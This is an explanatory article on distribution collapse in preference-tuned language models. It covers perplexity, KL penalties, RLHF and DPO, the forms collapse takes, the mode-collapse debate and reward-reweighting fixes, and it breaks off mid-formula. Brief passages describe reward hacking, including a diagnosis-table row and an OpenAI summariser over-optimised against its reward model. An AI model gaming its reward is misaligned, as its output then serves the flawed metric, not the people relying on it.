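# Distribution collapse in preference-tuned language models: causes, perplexity surges and diagnosis

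## Language models, preference tuning and perplexity

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model to favour some responses over others, usually those that people or another model judged better. Sometimes this damages the model. It may repeat one token endlessly, output strings of unrelated words, or show a perplexity on ordinary English, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, thousands of times higher than before. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, used the term "distribution collapse" for this kind of damage under reinforcement learning, and the term also fits other tuning methods. This section explains what the distribution is, how tuning changes it, and how perplexity measures the change.

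### The distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network first computes raw scores, or logits, of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all four results, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Since the probabilities must add up to one, lowering the probability of one word raises the combined probability of the others.

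To generate text, software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ the prompt, $y$ a response of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the response tokens before it. So a model that predicts one token at a time also defines a distribution over entire sequences.

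The product of many small probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities, instead. Every "log" below is a natural logarithm, so the unit is the nat. A difference of one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability. A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.69 nats, and a token with probability 0.01 has a log-probability of −4.61 nats.

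Two further quantities describe distributions as wholes. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution $p$ is over the tokens $v$ of the vocabulary:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

The four-word example has an entropy of 1.21 nats, a little under the maximum of 1.39, which occurs when all four words are equally likely. If tuning moved the probabilities to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, entropy would fall to 0.17 nats.

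The other quantity, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one distribution $p$ lies from another, $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. With the tuned probabilities as $p$ and the original ones as $q$, it is 0.68 nats, and swapping them gives 1.38 nats. The values differ because the divergence weights each token $v$ by $p(v)$, so tokens that $p$ rarely produces contribute little, even if they are common under $q$.

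### How developers train a model

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. At each position, the model receives the true preceding tokens (a practice called teacher forcing) and assigns a probability to the true next token. Training adjusts the model to lower the average negative log-probability of these tokens, which produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues with the same loss on a much smaller collection of instructions and good responses. Preference tuning follows, using prompts with two or more responses each and a label for which response is better.

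The training stages use vastly different amounts of data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the openly documented Olmo 3 family was trained on about 6 trillion tokens in main pretraining, about 2.3 million SFT examples and about 200,000 preference pairs. Preference tuning is not always the last stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another open pipeline, both follow it with reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify, such as a correct answer to a maths problem. If preference tuning damaged the model's distribution, reinforcement learning would start from that damaged distribution.

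### Two routes from preferences to a model

The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins by fitting a second network, the reward model, to the preference labels. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a labeller choosing $y_w$ depends on the difference between the two rewards:

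$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Fitting the reward model means making the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the scores up, subject to a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

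In this objective, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$; $r_\phi$ is the learned reward model, with parameters $\phi$; $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts; and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over responses that $\pi_\theta$ generates. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen checkpoint, usually the SFT model, but it can be a later one. For example, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reruns the OLMo 2 pipeline, and the reference model for each reinforcement learning stage is a frozen copy of the model that stage started from.

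The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from the reference. Implementations commonly subtract $\beta(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ from the reward of each sampled response. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that the tuned model has made 20 nats more likely than the reference did loses two points of reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting distribution. When $\beta = 0$, training maximizes only the reward, and Korbak and colleagues argue that collapse is then the optimum.

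Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The objective above has a known best solution, the reference distribution reweighted by the exponentiated reward. Rearranging that solution expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, and substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves a loss that developers can minimise directly on the preference pairs:

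$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The symbols mean the same as before, except that $\mathcal{D}$ now holds complete preference pairs. The model generates nothing during training. For a response $y$, $g(y)$ is its log-probability under the tuned model minus its log-probability under the reference model, in nats. The margin before scaling is $g$ for the chosen response minus $g$ for the rejected one. At the start of training, the two models assign the same probabilities, so both values of $g$ are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the margin grows.

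In direct preference optimisation (DPO), $\beta$ sets how wide the gap between $g(y_w)$ and $g(y_l)$ must be before the loss flattens out. With $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of two nats reduces the loss on a pair to 0.31. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same loss requires a gap of ten nats, so a small $\beta$ again allows larger departures from the reference. Unlike RLHF's objective, DPO's loss contains no term that measures the divergence. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as only implicit in the use of the reference model.

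Suppose tuning raises the log-probability of a chosen response by 2 nats and lowers that of the rejected response by 3, a gap of 5 nats. If tuning instead lowers the chosen response by 20 nats and the rejected one by 25, the gap is still 5 and the DPO loss is identical, although the chosen response has become 485 million times less likely. These numbers are invented, but Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2025) note in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the probability of preferred responses often falls during this kind of training.

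SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) is a popular variant of DPO that needs no reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the model in training, whereas DPO sums the log-probabilities over the whole response and compares the sum with a reference model's. SimPO also adds a target margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's.

### Perplexity and the size of a surge

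Perplexity converts log-probabilities into a single figure for how badly a model predicts a text. For a text $w$ of $N$ tokens it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(w) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

Take the sentence "The cat sat down." and suppose a model assigns its five tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Log-probability (nats) |
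|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| cat | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| sat | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| down | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| . | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The log-probabilities sum to −12.21, the average is −2.44, and the exponential of 2.44 is about 11.5. On average, the model predicts this sentence as well as if it were choosing evenly among 11 or 12 tokens at each step.

*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates perplexity as a number of options with a language of three words, red, green and blue, and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3, the number of possible words. A model that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89. Lower perplexity is usually better, but a text that mostly repeats one word can also get a very low perplexity from a model that expects that word. A perplexity figure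 means little unless we know which model scored which text. Jurafsky and Martin add that figures from two models are comparable only if their vocabularies are identical, as those of a tuned model and its base model normally are.

Because perplexity is an exponential, modest-looking changes in nats become very large ratios. If the average log-probability per token falls by $\Delta$ nats, perplexity rises by a factor of $e^{\Delta}$:

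| Rise in average negative log-probability (nats per token) | Perplexity multiplies by | "The cat sat down." goes from 11.5 to about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 31 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 85 |
| 5 | 148 | 1,700 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 253,000 |

A perplexity "thousands of times higher" is a rise of roughly seven to nine nats per token. For comparison, Jurafsky and Martin report results on Wall Street Journal text for two simple word-counting models. The model that ignores context has a perplexity of 962, while the one that uses the two preceding words reaches 109, an improvement of 2.2 nats per word.

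A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of exactly 32,000 on any text. A model with a higher perplexity, as in the last row of the table, must have moved probability away from the tokens that actually occur and concentrated it on others.

Preference tuning can cause distribution collapse even when the tuned model ranks responses almost perfectly. In *ECHO*, a 2026 preprint on open models of up to 14 billion parameters, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses about driving. Their loss compared average log-probabilities per token and used no reference model. On 600 held-out lists, the tuned model gave the best response the highest score 99.5% of the time, but when it generated text, almost every sample degenerated into repeating the token "textt".

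The researchers traced the failure to a shift that training had built up in the model's internal states. They added only this shift to untuned models and scored held-out responses again. In the four collapsing runs they checked, the scores of chosen and rejected responses both dropped by 15 to 65 nats per token, while the margin between them moved by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats. Even a drop of 15 nats per token multiplies perplexity by more than three million. Standard DPO at its usual setting did not collapse in the same study, so collapse is not inevitable, and the choice of loss clearly plays some part. But in the runs that failed, the ranking score did not reflect the damage, so a model can improve on its training metric while its distribution collapses.

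## What distribution collapse looks like

To explain distribution collapse, Korbak and colleagues first consider a language model trained only to maximise reward. The best policy for this model puts all its probability on the sequence with the highest reward, or on several sequences if they tie. They call the result a degenerate distribution. In practice, they write, samples become less fluent and less varied, which researchers can measure through perplexity, entropy and how often text repeats. The paper cites earlier reports of this damage in tasks ranging from translation to code generation.

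This account covers only concentration, but preference tuning can also scatter probability over tokens that don't fit the text. Suppose a base model gives each of ten sensible next words a probability of 9% and shares the remaining 10% among 30,000 others. If tuning cuts the sensible words to 1% each and spreads the other 90% evenly over the rest, entropy rises from 3.4 to 9.8 nats. Concentrating probability on a single word would instead lower entropy. Entropy can therefore rise or fall while most of the sensible words lose probability, so it cannot define the failure alone. Below, distribution collapse means that tuning has destroyed the model's distribution, either by concentrating probability on a few outputs or by spreading it over text that the base model considers very unlikely.

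Both kinds of damage come in degrees, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. Li and colleagues measure how much probability the tuning has removed from the base model's predictions and where that probability went. They count a run as collapsed once a single token has received most of the removed probability, or once most samples repeat text, end almost immediately or cycle through the forms of one word. Their counts of collapsed models exclude diffuse degradation, which they treat as a separate kind of damage.

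### The forms of collapse

In single-token collapse, one token dominates generation. A typical sample repeats the same string, like "textt" in the Llama-2-7B run described above. The token differs from model to model. In the same study, a Mistral model repeated a row of asterisks between slashes, and an OLMo 2 model repeated "contador", Spanish for "counter". Twelve of the 17 models that Li and colleagues tuned developed a dominant token. Reading a few samples does not always reveal the collapse. In Llama-3.1-8B, one token had absorbed 88% of the displaced probability, measured on rejected responses, but only 18% of the generated samples counted as degenerate.

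A collapsed model can also cycle through the forms of one word. Most samples from Qwen2.5-14B did this with "collision", and Gemma-2-9B did it with "crash". The driving data ranked responses by the severity of their consequences, which probably explains these words. Software that looks for exact repetition can completely miss this kind of collapse. The standard checks flagged none of the Gemma samples, although a single word stem dominated 11 of the 12 saved samples.

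Sometimes the loop is a phrase or several sentences long. In a typical sample, a story's narrator and another character exchange the same few lines over and over. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives this example from OpenAI's davinci, which had no preference tuning. Three of davinci's ten continuations of the story fell into loops. Base models do this often, particularly when the software always picks the most likely token. With that setting, the untuned Llama-2-7B in Li and colleagues' study repeated itself on 27% of prompts, compared with at least 78% in every run that used their per-token ranking loss. Repeated phrases are therefore evidence of collapse only if they have become much more common since tuning.

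In diffuse degradation, a typical sample is a string of unrelated words. Li and colleagues observed this when they tuned the Llama-2-7B base model with SimPO at its usual settings. Fewer than 1% of the samples were repetitive or nearly empty, so the problem did not show up in the repetition checks. It did show up in the base model's log-probabilities: the samples had a negative log-probability of 3.1 to 4.3 nats per token, compared with about 1.5 for the base model's own text. With three times as much training and all parameters trainable, most samples became degenerate by the standard checks too, so a run can move from one form of collapse to another.

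### Problems that resemble collapse

Several other problems can make a tuned model look broken or repetitive. A quick test can usually distinguish them from collapse, though some can occur alongside it.

| Problem | What happens | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood displacement | Chosen responses become less probable while the preference loss improves | Generate text. If it is as fluent and varied as before, the model has not collapsed. |
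| Ordinary loss of diversity | Answers to the same prompt become more alike | Sample several prompts many times each. If the answers are fluent and fit their prompts, the distribution has only narrowed. |
| Reward hacking in fluent text | The model exploits a flaw in the reward | Ask people to rate the samples. Hacked text reads fluently and earns a high reward but a poor human rating. |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Training on new material erodes older skills or knowledge | Measure perplexity by subject and language. Forgetting raises it mainly in areas that the tuning data neglected. |
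| Model collapse | Successive models train on generated text and lose rare content | Check the training history. Without generated training data, this cannot be the cause. |
| Failed evaluation | The prompt format, sampling settings or software are wrong | Run the untuned model through the same pipeline. If it fails too, suspect the pipeline. |

Li and colleagues describe likelihood displacement as routine and, in isolation, harmless. Its effect depends on where the lost probability goes. In one of their runs, on Llama-3.2-3B, the log-probability of rejected responses fell by more than 30 nats per token, but the probability moved to ordinary tokens and the samples stayed nearly as fluent as the base model's.

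Reward hacking is harder to distinguish from collapse because a hacked model often repeats itself too. The pseudonymous researcher janus describes a borderline case in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). OpenAI had trained a summarisation model too hard against a reward model learned from human feedback, and its summaries all followed one odd template, with recurring misspellings such as "postponees". The model could still summarise almost any post from an advice forum within that template, so its output did depend on the prompt. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the two by pointing out that a flawed reward can make collapse worse but is not necessary for it, since maximising a perfect reward would also produce a degenerate distribution.

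"Model collapse" usually refers to a different process, in which models train on the output of earlier models and gradually lose the rare parts of the distribution. The two can overlap in online preference tuning, where the model learns from responses it generates during training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that this makes collapse more likely, because the training data become less diverse as the model's responses do.

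Sampling settings can produce text that looks like diffuse degradation. The software divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax, so a higher temperature flattens the distribution. Janus found that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 quickly produced word salad at a temperature of 1.9, while its answers at 1.4 were much the same as at the normal setting of 1. Someone who saw only the samples at 1.9 might wrongly conclude that tuning, rather than the temperature, had scattered the model's probabilities.

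### Ordinary narrowing after post-training

Post-trained models commonly give less varied answers than their base models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* traces this loss of variety through 13 published 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

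The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including maths, coding, summaries and stories. They converted each answer into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the average distance between answers to the same prompt. The table shows how much this distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Model line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
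|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

SFT accounts for most of the loss in both full pipelines. The researchers link the steeper fall in Think to its SFT data, which came from only two teacher models, while Instruct's data came from a wider range of sources. This is plausible, but they compared finished models and did not retrain any on different data. Instruct's SFT also started from the Think SFT checkpoint, so its smaller loss includes a partial recovery from the loss in Think's SFT.

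The models in this study gave a narrower range of answers after post-training but did not break down. By one measure, 16 answers contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers before post-training and 1.8 after, but the vocabulary and phrasing stayed as varied or became more so. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 56% for the base model to 93% for Think. A judge model preferred the stories of both tuned lines to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

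Some of the lost variety came from models giving fewer wrong answers. When the researchers looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the fall in diversity remained on the coding test HumanEval, but 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. The same measured loss can therefore mean fewer mistakes on one task and more similar correct answers on another.

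Lanchantin and colleagues describe a similar narrowing, which they call "alignment collapse". They argue that reward maximisation does not favour spreading probability over several equally good responses, since putting it all on one of them gives the same expected reward. A KL penalty weakens this effect, but much of it can remain when β is small.

One study asked for a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time, and changing the temperature did not help without a sharp drop in quality. Standard DPO reduced variety further. The researchers then kept the DPO loss but changed the preference pairs. The chosen response was the most unusual one above a quality threshold, and the rejected response was the most common one below a threshold. Where all valid responses were equally good, they compared rare ones with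 common ones directly. Online training with these pairs produced up to 45.6% more diversity than online DPO, with better quality.

This suggests that the narrowing depends on which pairs developers select as well as on the loss. It also shows that "alignment collapse" can differ greatly from distribution collapse. A model that calls a tenth of its characters Astrid doesn't vary names enough, but it still writes readable descriptions and uses other names most of the time.

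### The dispute over RLHF and mode collapse

People often call a strong bias towards particular answers "mode collapse", a term janus borrowed from research on generative adversarial networks. When janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?", the model gave almost the same answer every time, that there was no one answer. It frequently assigned individual tokens a probability above 99%. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older davinci model spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. When janus rewrote part of an answer, the model often still ended with nearly the same sentence.

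janus originally blamed RLHF in the post and its title, then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus added a correction to the post and announced it in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and highly rated model samples, and used RLHF for the next version, text-davinci-003. The observations still stand, but they are evidence about a different training method. janus still believed that RLHF can cause the same behaviour, and pointed to the summarisation model with the odd template.

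The Conjecture post tried the random-number test on text-davinci-003 and found no fixation on 97. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned ones. The post suggests that RLHF's KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, may preserve entropy.

This is fairly weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. Four prompts are very few, and the first version of the comparison used davinci, which was not the base model of either tuned system. The Conjecture researchers also acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which appeared after they wrote the post, showed lower entropy and worse calibration after RLHF. (A model is well calibrated if answers to which it gives 80% probability are right about 80% of the time.)

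One commenter objected that next-token entropy is the wrong thing to measure. The commenter mentioned an earlier model whose stories all ended in a wedding party. Such a model might have many options for each word and still reach the same ending. The commenter also found text-davinci-003's poems far more uniform than text-davinci-002's. This is a personal impression, but a random-number test would miss that kind of sameness.

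In Olmo 3, SFT removed more diversity than any later stage, which makes it unlikely that RLHF is uniquely responsible for mode collapse. The results don't rule out RLHF as a cause, because Olmo's reinforcement learning used rewards that a program could check. A reward model trained on human preferences might narrow the output more.

### A model with one excellent answer

A model's distribution is degenerate, in Korbak and colleagues' sense, if the model puts practically all its probability on one answer to a prompt, however good that answer is. A model can also give the same answer every time without having collapsed, if the developer has set the software to pick the most likely token each time. That setting leaves the model's probabilities for other answers intact.

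Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to preserve the model's full distribution of outputs, though they accept that there is a case for wanting only the best translation or summary. First, developers can use the distribution to measure the model's uncertainty, which matters when mistakes have serious consequences. Second, a model's single most likely output is often poor, so methods that draw on the whole distribution can do better. One such method samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common final answer.

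The Olmo 3 study offers some support for the second reason. On a set of algebra problems, two of its models each answered about 49% correctly with one attempt. Voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers, raised accuracy by about 15 points for the model with more varied correct solutions and by about 7 points for the other, which had half as much variety. Voting can add little when a model is already nearly always right. On GSM8K, it raised the Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

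A model that always gives the same excellent answer to a prompt has collapsed as a distribution, even if that answer serves the user well. Measuring its perplexity on other good answers to the same prompt would reveal the collapse, because the model now assigns them almost no probability. Korbak and colleagues leave prompts out of their formal argument for simplicity, but in practice it matters a great deal whether the model has one answer for each prompt or one answer for all of them. A user might never notice the first case, which is ordinary narrowing taken to its limit, but a model with one answer for all prompts would be useless for almost every request.

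## Why reward maximisation concentrates probability, and what the KL penalty changes

The degenerate optimum that Korbak and colleagues describe follows from the definition of expected reward, which is an average of the rewards weighted by the model's own probabilities:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y} \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The model starts with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so its expected reward is 0.835. Moving one percentage point of probability from A to C raises the expected reward by 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002. Any move from a lower-scoring response to a higher-scoring one raises it, however small the difference between their scores, so the expected reward is highest when C has all the probability.

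A perfect reward doesn't prevent this concentration. Even if 0.8 and 0.9 are the scores people would give A and B, the best policy never produces either. Better exploration doesn't help because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the optimum would be the same if training sampled every possible sequence equally often. Adding several rewards together doesn't help either, since the sum is another reward.

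### The optimum with a KL penalty

The KL penalty changes the optimum, and a short derivation shows how. For a single prompt, which the notation can then leave out, the RLHF objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The reward $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, which allows us to merge the two sums:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

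This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't add up to one. Dividing them by their total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, turns them into a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This is the reference distribution with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward. DPO starts from the same formula, but pairwise losses can also fail in other ways.

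For the three responses above, a β of 0.1 multiplies the reference probabilities by the exponentials of 8, 9 and 10, which are about 2,981, 8,103 and 22,026. Dividing each product by their total gives the fourth column of this table. The last column repeats the calculation with a β of 0.01.

| Response | Reward | Reference model | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 70% | 40.0% | 0.000003% |
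| B | 0.9 | 25% | 38.9% | 0.02% |
| C | 1.0 | 5% | 21.1% | 99.98% |

At β = 0.1, expected reward rises from 0.835 to 0.881, the optimum has a KL divergence of 0.25 nats from the reference, and all three responses remain common. At β = 0.01, the divergence is 2.99 nats and the model would almost always answer C.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the penalty rules out mode collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every response that the reference model could produce. The mathematics is correct, but the guarantee is weak. With β at 0.01, A would appear about three times in 100 million samples.

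### Reading the optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, a text with a 90% chance of being inoffensive keeps 90% of its original weight, and a text with a 10% chance keeps 10%. Rescaling the weights to sum to one gives the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive.

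A smaller β makes the evidence count for more. A β of 0.1 raises each text's chance of being judged inoffensive to the tenth power, so the first text keeps 35% of its weight and the second keeps one ten-billionth. We would make the same update if ten independent judges had all found the text inoffensive. A developer who sets β very low is in effect treating one reward score as overwhelming evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian reading offers little guidance on choices such as which β to use.

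The derivation also shows that maximising the penalised reward amounts to matching a target distribution, $\pi^*$. Reward maximisation combines the choice of target with the method of approximating it, and Korbak and colleagues therefore suggest making these two decisions separately. The target need not come from exponentiating a reward. To stop a model from swearing, developers could keep the reference model's relative probabilities for all clean texts and set the probability of every other text to zero. Probability would not concentrate on a single clean text, and developers could sample from this target without any training by discarding every response that contains a swear word and drawing another.

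Training can also match a target through the opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, usually called the forward KL. It weights each response by its probability under the target, so the loss is large if the model drops a response the target often produces. Korbak and colleagues cite one such method, Generative Distributional Control, which performs about as well as RL with a KL penalty. Reward maximisation degenerates without a penalty, while this method works without maximising reward, so they credit the divergence with preserving the distribution.

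The forward KL requires samples from the target, which developers usually can't draw directly. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) avoids this problem by building a small target distribution over each group of responses that the model has just generated. The method replaces the forward KL with a squared error for numerical stability. It can rebalance the responses in a group, but the group won't include good responses that the model never generates.

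### Weak penalties and equal rewards

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual settings make $\pi^*$ itself narrow. The work later appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. If they are right, better optimisation would only bring the model closer to a collapsed target. Their argument rests on the odds between two responses at the optimum, where $Z$ cancels:

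$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

A weak KL penalty combined with varied rewards can make the target distribution narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. If the reference model assigns two responses equal probability, a reward difference of 0.1 at this setting makes the higher-reward response about 10⁴³ times more likely under the target distribution.

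The formula also shows that the penalty protects less against nonsense as β gets smaller. Suppose the reference model assigns a 100-token string of unrelated words a log-probability 3 nats per token lower than a sensible answer, a gap of 300 nats. At β = 0.1, the string would need 30 more points of reward to become as likely as the answer. At β = 0.001, it would need only 0.3, an error that a flawed reward model could easily make.

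The other route is equal rewards. A learned reward model gives most responses slightly different scores, but a program that checks answers typically gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last term of the formula is then zero for any two correct answers, so their relative odds stay the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model gives one correct solution a much higher probability than the others, the optimum will too.

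It is debatable whether this second case should be called "collapse". GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward response to have a high probability, and the optimum fails that standard. But it preserves the reference model's variety among correct answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that with rewards of 0 and 1, as the KL penalty weight β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. Of all distributions that give only correct answers, this is the closest to the reference model.

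The fix that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards so that all good responses become equally likely at the optimum. It takes the good response that the reference model finds most likely as an anchor, then gives each other good response the anchor's reward plus a bonus for being rarer:

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

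In this formula, $z$ is the anchor, and responses below a quality threshold keep their original rewards. If A, B and C all counted as good, A would be the anchor. At β = 0.1, the adjusted rewards would be 0.80, 0.90 and 1.06, and the optimum would give each response a probability of one third. However, the method ignores differences in quality above the threshold.

An experiment tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With the adjusted rewards, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

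The optimum can't fully explain this result, because it keeps the base model's odds between 1 and 2. A run that settled on 2 must have moved away from the optimum. The KL penalty does little to prevent this. Dropping one of two equally likely answers adds only 0.69 nats to the divergence, which at β = 0.03 lowers the objective by about 0.02, compared with a reward of 1.

Results on open-ended questions were more mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with MARA and with GRPO, a standard RL method that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. On test questions, MARA's two versions scored 1.45 and 1.60 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. They also produced slightly more distinct answers. However, a measure of variety in meaning was 0.19 for all three trained models, below the untrained model's 0.22.

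### How training can miss a diverse optimum

A model may be unable to represent the target. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which are correct if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. His model predicts the last token from the middle one alone, so it cannot directly copy the first. The easiest way for it to be reliably correct is to repeat the same token throughout.

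At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. In both cases, the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 received almost no probability, although they hold about half of it in the filtered base model. The same model could have matched the filtered distribution much more closely, but one of the closest versions was correct only 39% of the time, and a small β favours correctness over everything else.

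Dymetman also gave the model access to both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the target exactly. The model's distribution still collapsed under gradient descent when β was small. The toy example therefore shows that a diverse optimum does not guarantee a diverse trained model, though Dymetman presents the extension to real language models as a qualitative prediction rather than a theorem.

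Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a feedback loop that could drive this. They analyse an idealised learner that chooses directly among outcomes and follows the gradient of expected reward without noise. An outcome's advantage, $a$, is its reward minus the current average. The log-odds between two outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ then change at the rate

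$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

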